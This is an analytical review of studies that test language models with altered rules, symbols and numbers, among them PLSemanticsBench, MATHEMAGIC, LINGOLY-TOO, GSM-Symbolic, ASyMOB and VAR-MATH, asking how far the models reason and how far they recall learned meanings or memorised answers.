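Both derivations rewrite the same parts in the same order, so the shift doesn't make the task longer. A wrong answer can also show where the model went wrong. An answer of 6 suggests that it used the old meanings throughout, while 2 suggests that it used the new meaning of + but the old meaning of −.

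Some expressions have the same value under both readings. For example, (7 + 3) − 3 equals 7 either way. A generator should therefore compute each answer under both readings and drop the expressions whose answers match, or at least report how many there are.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made this method well known. It compared how models did on 11 ordinary tasks and on altered versions of them. One altered task was addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89 because each column carries at nine. Another swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and the other models tested usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did worse than on the originals. Because a wrong answer could come from misreading the prompt, separate questions checked whether a model had understood the altered conditions. The models tended to do better in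 bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. The procedure for adding is the same in every base, so this suggests that their ability to add came partly from learning particular bases.

### A small programming language with changed rules

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to running computer programs. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small version of the programming language C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and while loops. The prompt includes the language's formal semantics, a complete set of rules for what each piece of a program does, so in principle a model could run the programs without ever having seen C.

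Running a program under such rules is a form of rewriting. Each step rewrites the remaining program, the current values of the variables, or both:

```
x = 2 + 3;     x is 0
x = 5;         x is 0
(finished)     x is 5
```

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two ways. The small-step version has 78 rules, including three for addition: one simplifies the left side, one simplifies the right side, and one adds the two numbers. The other version uses the K framework, a tool for defining languages by rewriting, and has 36 rules because one rule often covers several small steps.

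They then changed the symbols in two ways. The first swaps + with −, × with ÷, < with >, "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The second replaces every operator and keyword, including `while` and `if`, with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any modern text uses.

A fair comparison requires each program to take the same steps whatever its symbols mean. Thimmaiah and colleagues describe the programs as identical, but if the text were unchanged, a loop meant to run while i < 10 would often end immediately once < meant "greater than". Their prompt templates have placeholders for the operators, which suggests that the program text changed along with the rules so that the loop still takes the same steps.

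The programs came from three sources. People adapted one set from coding exercises and replaced meaningful variable names with random ones. A language model translated another set from competition solutions in C++. A fuzzer, a program that writes random but valid code, produced the third.

| Program set | Programs | Median lines | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 | 20 |
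| Translated | 165 | 106 | 180 |
| Random | 165 | 794 | 190 |

Before the main test, the models matched rules with plain-English descriptions in multiple-choice questions. Most of the 11 models scored close to 100%, whether the symbols were standard or changed, so they could read the notation. The newest model was GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on the main test.

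### Results by model

The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which a model got all of them right. The last four models are not reasoning models, and their figures are for prompts that asked for a chain of thought.

| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: exchanged | K rules: novel | Small-step: standard | Small-step: exchanged | Small-step: novel |
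|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
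| Qwen2.5 32B | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |

Thimmaiah and colleagues summarize their results as accuracy of up to 90% under standard meanings, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points under new ones. In the individual results, however, three models reached 100% under standard meanings, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell by 92 points when the operators were swapped.

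A high score under standard meanings is weak evidence that a model is following the rules it was given, because the models had already learned C. Without any rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini still got every program right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93%. When the symbols have new meanings, a model needs the rules to work out the correct answer.

With small-step rules, eight of the 11 models scored below 10% on exchanged operators, but all eight did much better with novel symbols. The usual meanings of + and < were evidently a large part of the problem, because an inability to apply formal rules should have hurt the models about equally in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with either change, so not all language models have this problem.

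Accuracy also depended heavily on how the rules were written. With exchanged operators, QwQ 32B got 71% of the programs right under the K rules and 7% under the small-step rules, although the operators had the same new meanings in both. For o3-mini, the small-step rules were easier. A single score is therefore not a good measure of how strongly the old meanings influence a model's answers.

### Occasional slips or a complete return to old meanings?

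A model could score as low as 3% even if it usually applies the new meanings correctly. If a program uses exchanged operators 20 times and the model has a 16% chance of getting each one wrong, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%.

The effect of written reasoning suggests a more systematic cause. Without a chain of thought, the four non-reasoning models got 24% to 33% of programs right under standard meanings and 4% to 6% with exchanged operators. Asking for a chain of thought raised the scores under standard meanings to between 65% and 78%, but the scores with exchanged operators stayed between 2% and 8%. Better calculation doesn't help a model that uses the wrong meanings. This evidence is indirect, and counting how many wrong answers match the standard meanings would be a better test.

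A second task asked models to list, in order, the rules used to run short pieces of code in which no variable changes until the last step. Under the small-step rules, no model's score fell by more than nine points when the operators changed places, which doesn't support Thimmaiah and colleagues' conclusion that most models fail at this task too. The DeepSeek-R1 model that had dropped from 95% to 3% on final values dropped only from 47% to 38% here. To find the rule for +, a model can look for the one with a + on its left-hand side, which is equally easy whatever + means. The old meaning may interfere only when the model works out what the rule produces. Scores fell further under the K rules, by up to 28 points for o3-mini, so this can't be the whole explanation.

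The hardest task required the full trace, with every rule in order and the value of every variable after each step. Only four models got any human-written program completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35%, with small-step rules and changed symbols. It scored 32% under standard meanings, a difference well within the margin of error for 162 programs, so the changed meanings did not cause its traces to fail.

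Gemini also got 98% of the final values right with exchanged operators, so most of its traces must have contained mistakes that didn't affect the result, such as leaving out a rule. Even a small error rate per step could explain this, since a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about 36% of 20-step traces without a mistake.

### Larger programs

Exchanging operators lowered Gemini's score more on larger programs. With small-step rules, its score fell by one point on the human-written programs, seven on the translated ones (from 94% to 87%) and 30 on the random ones (from 69% to 39%). GPT-5-mini's score fell by 21, 30 and 38 points respectively.

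Random programs are over seven times as long as the translated ones, and their code has no purpose that a model could recognise and use to check its work. These differences might explain Gemini's sudden drop on random programs. The number of steps can't, since the translated programs take almost as many. Novel symbols lowered Gemini's score by 22 points on the random programs, though they hadn't lowered it on the human-written ones. The model was unlikely to know any earlier meaning for these symbols, so an old meaning can't have caused that drop.

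### Unfamiliar symbols and extra tokens

Exchanging + and − doesn't change the number of tokens, so tokenization can't explain the low scores for exchanged operators. Novel symbols increase the number, because a tokenizer may need several tokens for one rare letter. With GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer, they raised the median length of human-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens, and that of random programs from 9,183 to 19,016.

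To see whether this extra length was to blame, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the rare letters with symbols that take up exactly one token each. They tested GPT-4o-mini on the human-written programs:

| Rules and prompt | Rare letters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step, direct answer | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step, chain of thought | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K, direct answer | 8.2% | 6.2% |
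| K, chain of thought | 18.1% | 16.9% |

Shorter prompts didn't help, so for this model the extra tokens were probably not the main cause. The check is limited, though. It covers one weak model on short programs, and the chain-of-thought scores with rare letters are lower than those in the main results (27% for small-step rules and 38% for K rules). That unexplained gap is larger than any effect in the table. The check also doesn't show whether the extra length hurt performance on random programs, where novel symbols added almost 10,000 tokens.

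The alphabet comparison in TMBench uses no rare letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores hardly depended on the alphabet, which shows that it can cope with a change of labels. Wu and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that Gemini relies on reasoning rather than "superficial statistical correlations", because no symbol's usual meaning conflicts with the rules. The digit 3 in a tag system, for example, is only a label, and its usual meaning doesn't suggest a different next step. PLSemanticsBench provides stronger evidence that Gemini can also override an old meaning.

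### Familiar proofs in changed notation

A new symbol can also make it harder for a model to recall something it has seen before. Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025), in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, tested this with two textbook theorems of logic. They replaced the arrow that means "implies" with a spade, so that the axiom P → (Q → P) became P ♠ (Q ♠ P). The prompt supplied the axioms and the one rule of inference, so every proof in the old notation has an exact counterpart in the new one.

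One of the researchers, who has a master's degree in mathematics, compared the models' proofs with a reference proof step by step. Claude 3 Opus did best. When the prompt contained only the axioms it needed, it got 87% of the steps right with arrows and 72% with spades. When it had to choose from all 14 axioms, it got 67% and 33%. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues highlight the fall from 87% to 33%, but that fall reflects both the new symbol and the longer list of axioms. Changing only the symbol lowered the score by 15 points with the shorter list and 33 with the full one.

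In five of the ten comparisons between arrows and spades, the models were more likely to produce a proof that used only the supplied axioms and rules when the symbol was a spade. The arrow may have led them to use facts from outside the task, but the study is too small to establish this. It tested five models from 2024 or earlier on two theorems, with three attempts at each.

### Changing the rules of arithmetic

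*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often models revert to the usual meanings of symbols. It took single calculations from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and altered arithmetic in nine ways. One alteration gives an operator a different meaning, so that + might mean "multiply". Others swap two digits, reverse the digits of every number, add a constant to the result or write the result in another base. A random seed determines the details, and each model answered five sets of 405 questions.

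In some prompts, a sentence in plain English stated the new rule. In others, the model had to infer the rule from solved examples:

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples | 512 examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 96.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5% | 86.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 81.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 76.9% | 47.2% |

On about 20% of the questions, the ordinary answer happens to be right under the new rule as well, so a model that ignored every change would still score 20%. If a model applies the new rule on a share r of the questions and gives the ordinary answer on the rest, its score is

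```
score  =  r + 0.2 × (1 − r)
```

For the stated rule without examples, this gives r ≈ 80% for GPT-5 and 64% for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini did much better here than on programs with exchanged operators, where it got only 2% to 3% right. Two differences may explain the gap. These tasks are single calculations, and a model that used the right meaning 64% of the time would get ten operators in a row right only about 1% of the time. The rule was also right next to the question, in plain English, while the programs came with dozens of formal rules.

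GPT-5 gained almost 13 points when it was given examples in addition to the rule, which suggests that some errors in the table came from unclear wording rather than from the symbols' usual meanings. One rule exchanges the digits 1 and 7. By O'Brien and colleagues' definition, the exchange applies to the numbers in the question and again to the result, so 10 × 3 becomes 70 × 3 = 210 and then 270. However, an illustrative prompt in their paper gives the answer as 210.

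Their breakdown of Qwen2.5 72B's errors separates the causes better. When the model had to infer the rule, more examples usually reduced answers based on ordinary arithmetic but increased failed attempts at the new rule. For exchanged or reversed digits, it often went back to ordinary arithmetic even after 512 examples. Stating the rule made it do worse on one alteration, which rotates the digits of each number. Many of these rotations leave a number unchanged, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may have expected a new rule always to produce a new answer.

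More practice with ordinary mathematics seems to strengthen the habit. After 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while Alibaba's specialised mathematics version scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the examples. Training on altered arithmetic didn't reliably remove the habit. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the general version on eight alterations and tested it on the ninth, its score rose 31 points if the ninth only changed the sign of the result, but fell 25 points if the ninth exchanged digits.

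### Languages in disguise

Language puzzles can separate a memorised answer from other useful knowledge. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. Unlike in PLSemanticsBench, the rules are not in the prompt.

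Khouja and colleagues disguised each language by exchanging its letters while preserving the patterns that the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. A disguise may replace the pair e and i with another pair of vowels, but splitting the pair would destroy the pattern.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and the top score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%. Several results suggest that knowledge of the real languages was part of the reason:

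- With the information needed to solve the problems removed from the prompt, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right but only 2% of the disguised ones. It had translated an English sentence directly into Welsh, for instance.
- On the harder problems, the disguise cost more when the language had more speakers.
- Scores also fell on five problems from the 2025 competition that nobody had yet published online, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

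Khouja and colleagues also tested whether disguising the puzzles lowers scores by producing awkward tokens. They gave Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, the puzzles tokenized one character at a time. Its score on disguised problems fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, so awkward tokens don't appear to have been lowering its score. But the model failed at least 91% of the questions in every condition, so this result provides little evidence either way.

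They also scored each problem by a model's worst result across the original and disguised versions, which reduced GPT-5's score to 29%. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some of that drop would occur even if every version were equally hard, because the lowest of several scores is almost always below their average.

### Do people slip too?

One objection to all these experiments is that people also make mistakes when symbols change their meaning. In 1935, the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, such as "red" in blue ink. They took about 74% longer than when naming the colours of plain squares, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the instructions.

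*Reasoning or Reciting?* anticipated the objection. It suggested that people might do worse under altered conditions when short of time, but could find the right answers if they had enough time to check and revise. This is plausible for swapped plus and minus signs, but the study didn't test it on people. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test people either, partly because of the cost.

Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 people one of six relatively easy language problems, randomly assigning either the original or a disguised version. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions, a fall of 5.7 points. On the same six problems, the scores of the models they tested fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, or 12.8 points. If unfamiliar spelling lowers scores equally for people and models, it could account for a little under half of the models' fall.

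The human figure is quite uncertain. Random answers would have scored about 9%, and only half of the participants beat the random score for their problem. After adjusting for differences between problems, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 12 points to no loss. The models' figure also depends on how it is calculated. Elsewhere in the paper, Khouja and colleagues report that the models fell by an average of 8.6 points on these six problems, and they describe the fall for reasoning models as similar to that for people.

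The participants had also almost certainly never learned languages such as Warlpiri or Kabyle, so they had no old meanings to override. Their lower scores measure the effect of strange spelling, which is closer to the novel symbols in PLSemanticsBench than to the exchanged operators. A fairer comparison for exchanged operators would give experienced C programmers the same rules and programs, with paper and plenty of time. They would no doubt make occasional mistakes, but it would be surprising if their accuracy fell from 98% to 7% after the change, as QwQ 32B's did.

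## Experiments that alter known algebra and word problems

Testers can also alter a problem that models have probably seen before, without changing what any symbol means. They swap the numbers or names, add constants or insert an irrelevant sentence, and compare scores on the original and its variants. A lower score on the variants can have different causes, though researchers often take it as a sign that a model memorised the originals.

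*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) creates variants of problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. In one original, a child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in total, and the question is how many balls are in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. A template replaces the names and numbers with variables, so a program can change the three counts to 87, 95 and 66 and the total to 412, which makes the answer 164.

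### Why a score may fall

A model may fail the new version because the original was in its training data and it memorized the answer 14, which would be contamination. But the new version is also harder, because its sums have more digits and more carrying. The model may also be able to apply the method and still make an occasional mistake.

These causes affect scores differently. Careless slips are as likely on the original problem as on an equally hard variant, so they lower both averages by the same amount, though they matter more if a model has to get every variant right. Greater difficulty lowers scores even on problems no model has seen, while contamination only affects problems that were in the training data.

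A tester can match the difficulty of the original problems by drawing new numbers that have as many digits and require as many carries. As a further control, the tester can write new problems, keep them private and vary them in the same way. If a model scores eight points lower on variants of the published problems than on the originals, but five points lower on variants of the private ones, contamination probably explains only about three of the eight points.

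### New numbers in school problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, using prompts with eight solved examples. These four had fewer than 10 billion parameters:

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
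| Mathstral-7b | 80% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8b | 74% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

New names did no harm by themselves. GPT-4o's score barely moved even when both names and numbers changed (95% to 94.9%).

Longer questions were harder for most models. One template asks for the price of a phone call, and extra clauses add a second price drop and then a discount. With two added clauses, Gemma2-9b fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%, while the reasoning model o1-preview stayed at about 94%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". But extra clauses usually require more calculations, so occasional errors would also lower the scores.

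### How large was the fall?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the statistics in Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper soon after it first appeared in October 2024. A score on 100 original questions is quite uncertain. Gemma2-9b's 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its score on the variants. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported significant differences for most of the models they checked, but their test treated the score on the originals as exact.

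The critics' test also has a weakness, because it treats originals and variants as unrelated questions although they share templates, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The 50 sets of variants allow a better test, since each fills the same 100 templates with new names and numbers. Gemma2-9b's scores on these sets have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and its score on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above their average. Nine of the 25 models are at least two standard deviations above, when about one would be expected by chance. Several of the nine are versions of the same model, but the fall in scores on the variants was probably real for some of the nine.

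Its cause is less clear. The toy template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original question, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two small models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all templates. For Llama3-8b, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report that their number ranges stay within the limits where models calculate accurately. Still, their variants didn't match the originals in difficulty closely enough to show that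 contamination caused the drop.

### Kiwis that are smaller than average

Accuracy fell most when irrelevant clauses were added to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

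Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse than on the original problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then put eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, into the prompt. Phi-3-medium hardly improved (29.4% to 30.2%), but Mistral-7b, which is weaker on ordinary questions, rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. Copying the steps of the examples and ignoring the new clause would give the right answers, so a high score here isn't evidence of understanding either.

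A rerun in 2026 tested GPT-4o again, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original set of irrelevant clauses was never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 of these clauses were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take each clause into account, and classed only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. It passed a clause about a bulk discount on orders larger than the one in the question, but failed one about a review that downgraded three of a player's baskets from three points to two, which may well change the player's total.

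The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study with all 945 clauses, but only by zero to two points with the 117, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the original paper appeared, so progress since 2024 can't explain why its loss disappeared. More likely, many of the "irrelevant" clauses looked relevant.

This doesn't settle what happened in the original test, whose clauses may have been better. A set of 117 questions also leaves a margin of error of about four points for a model that gets 95% right. A language model chose which clauses to keep, so it may have favoured those that language models find easy to ignore. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with the first judge's 12%, and the losses in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero. Having people solve the same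 questions would be a better check. The right answer to Oliver's problem is 190, because small kiwis still count, but some people would probably wonder why the question mentions their size.

### One limit and its 298 variants

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) avoided ambiguous wording in *ASyMOB* by using problems that are almost entirely formulas. They began with 100 university-level "seed" problems, 55 from existing tests and competitions and 45 new ones. The seeds are 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a family of special functions defined by series. They generated a set of 35,368 problems from these seeds.

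One seed asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0. For small x, the solution is:

```
2 tan(x/2)/x         ≈  1 + x²/12
(1 + x²/12)^(3/x²)   →  e^(3/12)  =  e^(1/4)
```

Shalyt and colleagues added three positive constants to this problem by hand:

```
A · (2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²)   →   A · e^(C/4)
```

The method stays the same. Bx approaches 0 just as x did, so B drops out, while C multiplies the exponent and A multiplies the result. A program then made the remaining variants:

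| Change | Example | Answer | From this seed | In the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A, B and C added | A · e^(C/4) | 7 | 1,348 |
| Numbers for all symbols | A = 17, B = 91, C = 57 | 17 · e^(57/4) | 11 | 1,100 |
| One number only | C = 838310 | e^(838310/4) | 30 | 3,490 |
| Repeated random numbers | Two or three digits each | Varies | 100 | 10,000 |
| Easy identities | Exponent times sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx) | e^(1/4) | 75 | 9,665 |
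| Hard identities | See below | e^(1/4) | 75 | 9,665 |

The seven symbolic variants are the possible selections of one, two or three constants. The numbers have up to ten digits, and "zero digits" means that every constant is 1. The identities are expressions that always equal 1, so they make a problem look different without changing its answer. A hard one is sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx). The logarithm equals the inverse sinh of Qx, so the numerator simplifies to Qx and the fraction to 1. Simplifying these expressions is ordinary term rewriting, except that the model has to supply the rules and choose which ones to apply.

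The constants must not require a new method. For example, x²eˣ in an integral can become x²e^(Fx), because a simple substitution deals with F, but it can't become x^(2B)eˣ, because the answer would then involve the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers.

A correct answer can take many forms, so the scoring program uses SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly), to check whether the difference between the model's answer and the stored one simplifies to zero. It also compares the two answers' values at five random points, and accepts the model's answer if either check succeeds. Shalyt and colleagues left out answers that SymPy couldn't read, about 4% of those extracted. They note that these were usually broken or irrelevant, so leaving them out makes the scores slightly too generous.

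### Scores by type of change

The models had no access to code in these runs. "Numbers" combines the two kinds of numeric change, and "Repeated" covers the repeated random numbers:

| Model | Seeds | Symbols | Numbers | Identities | Repeated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 84.7% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 78.3% |
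| o4-mini | 95% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 38.7% | 58.8% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 79% | 65.6% | 59.8% | 39.8% | 50.1% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 64.2% | 59.5% | 39.2% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 65% | 50.6% | 48.2% | 28.5% | 36.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 22.8% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
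| Nemotron-Super-49B | 48% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 18.9% | 23.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 9.3% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 50% | 30.4% | 30.3% | 4.7% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 26.9% | 27.6% | 3.8% | 17.6% | 11.8% |

Problems with identities make up 55% of the set, so they largely determine the overall score. The margins of error are wider than they would be for 35,368 independent problems, because variants of the same seed resemble each other. Shalyt and colleagues estimate that the set is equivalent to about 1,440 independent questions, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points.

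Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept more than 80% of their seed score on the full set, while no other model kept more than about 63%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that newer models may have made a sudden jump in robustness. The DeepSeek results point to a more specific cause, training for written reasoning. On problems with identities, R1 was 41 points ahead of V3, which shares its base. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained to write formal proofs, did hardly better than V3. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

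### Recall or difficulty?

The identities add work. Shalyt and colleagues checked that the models could simplify each one on its own, but a problem may contain up to five, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. The large drops in accuracy on these problems therefore don't show that the models had memorised the seeds.

Replacing every constant with 1 controls for difficulty much better, because a solver can delete the 1s. The change made some expressions only 3% to 4% longer, but in some cases it at least halved the success rate. Some of the weaker models evidently depended on the form of the problem.

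To see how much a leaked answer would help, Shalyt and colleagues put the seed problem and its answer into the prompt. With every constant set to 1, this raised GPT-4o's score by 27 points, Nemotron's by 43.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2. On variants with three-digit numbers or three symbols, the gains were 5.1, 6.8 and 2 points, respectively. Shalyt and colleagues think training on the seeds would help even less, but this isn't certain because training data could also include worked solutions, which teach the method as well as the answer.

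They also argue that generating new variants for each test protects against memorised answers. This is true of most variants with new symbols or numbers, but variants with added identities keep the seed's answer. A model that recognised the limit above inside a longer formula could answer e^(1/4) without simplifying anything. The three strongest models all did better on identities than on added symbols, which could be due to such recall or to skill at simplifying. The 45 new seeds could help to decide which. If adding identities lowers the strongest models' scores no more on these seeds than on the 55 older ones, recall is an unlikely explanation.

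### When running code helps

Five of the models could also run Python, and a second prompt asked them to use it:

| Model | Seeds, no code | Seeds, code | All, no code | All, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 76% | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 91% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 83% | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 92% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 87% | 78.5% | 69.5% |

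Using code more than doubled GPT-4o's overall score but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by nine points. SymPy on its own solves all 100 seed problems, partly because Shalyt and colleagues used computer algebra to check the seeds they chose. It solves only 39.2% of the full set, and 21.9% on identities. A strong model may therefore do worse by giving SymPy the whole problem than by solving it itself.

SymPy fails to reduce two of the five hard identities to 1, including the one with sinh, yet models solved many problems that contained them. WolframAlpha returned a wrong answer for the limit above with all three constants added. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to one integral, and computer algebra systems couldn't solve it either. When Shalyt and colleagues told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution first and then write code for a computer algebra system, GPT-4o chose the substitution and Mathematica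 carried out the exact calculation, which solved the integral.

### Requiring every variant to be right

A model that solves every version of some problems can have the same average score as one that solves only some versions of every problem. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) therefore gave credit for a problem only if a model solved all of its versions, of which there were up to five. They adapted two American mathematics competitions from 2023 and 2024, AMC23 (40 problems) and AIME24 (30 problems).

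One AMC problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region consists of four tilted squares, each with an area of 2, so the answer is 8. Yao and colleagues replaced every 1 with a, which makes the area 8a². A model that has only memorized the answer 8 fails when a is 2, because the area is then 32.

| Model | AMC23, original | AMC23, all variants | AIME24, original | AIME24, all variants |
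|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Light-R1-7B | 78.6% | 53.3% | 40.8% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| o4-mini-high | 100% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

This rule lowers scores even without contamination, because small chances of error accumulate across versions, as they do across the steps of a derivation. For example, o4-mini-high's 87.5% score on AMC23 is consistent with an independent 97.4% chance of solving each of five versions. Its 12.5-point loss amounts to only five of 40 problems in a single run.

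Yao and colleagues separated the two effects by also giving partial credit. The six 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 48% of their AMC23 scores under the strict rule, but only 15% with partial credit. Most of the loss therefore came from inconsistent answers. They attribute the remaining 15% to contamination, though harder numbers could also contribute. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* found to remember published problems, still lost 38% with partial credit.

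### Consistency in late 2026

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a similar rule to 18 recent models. Their test has 136 families of four closely related questions, some with images, which most people can answer without special knowledge. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

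```
C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One mistake in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product for its four questions, which estimates the chance of getting 16 tries right in a row. A model with one wrong answer in the whole family has 96% single-try accuracy but a consistency score of only 33%.

The five best models were right on about 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% for consistency:

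| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbols | The same, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |

If errors were independent and equally likely on every try, a single-try accuracy of 97% would give a consistency of only about 60%. The real figure is higher because models tend to fail the same question repeatedly. Among the top 12 models, most families with mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although people had checked that it was clear and followed the same logic as the others. A failure on one variant is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks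 the general skill.

The scores also don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they were over 16 tries.

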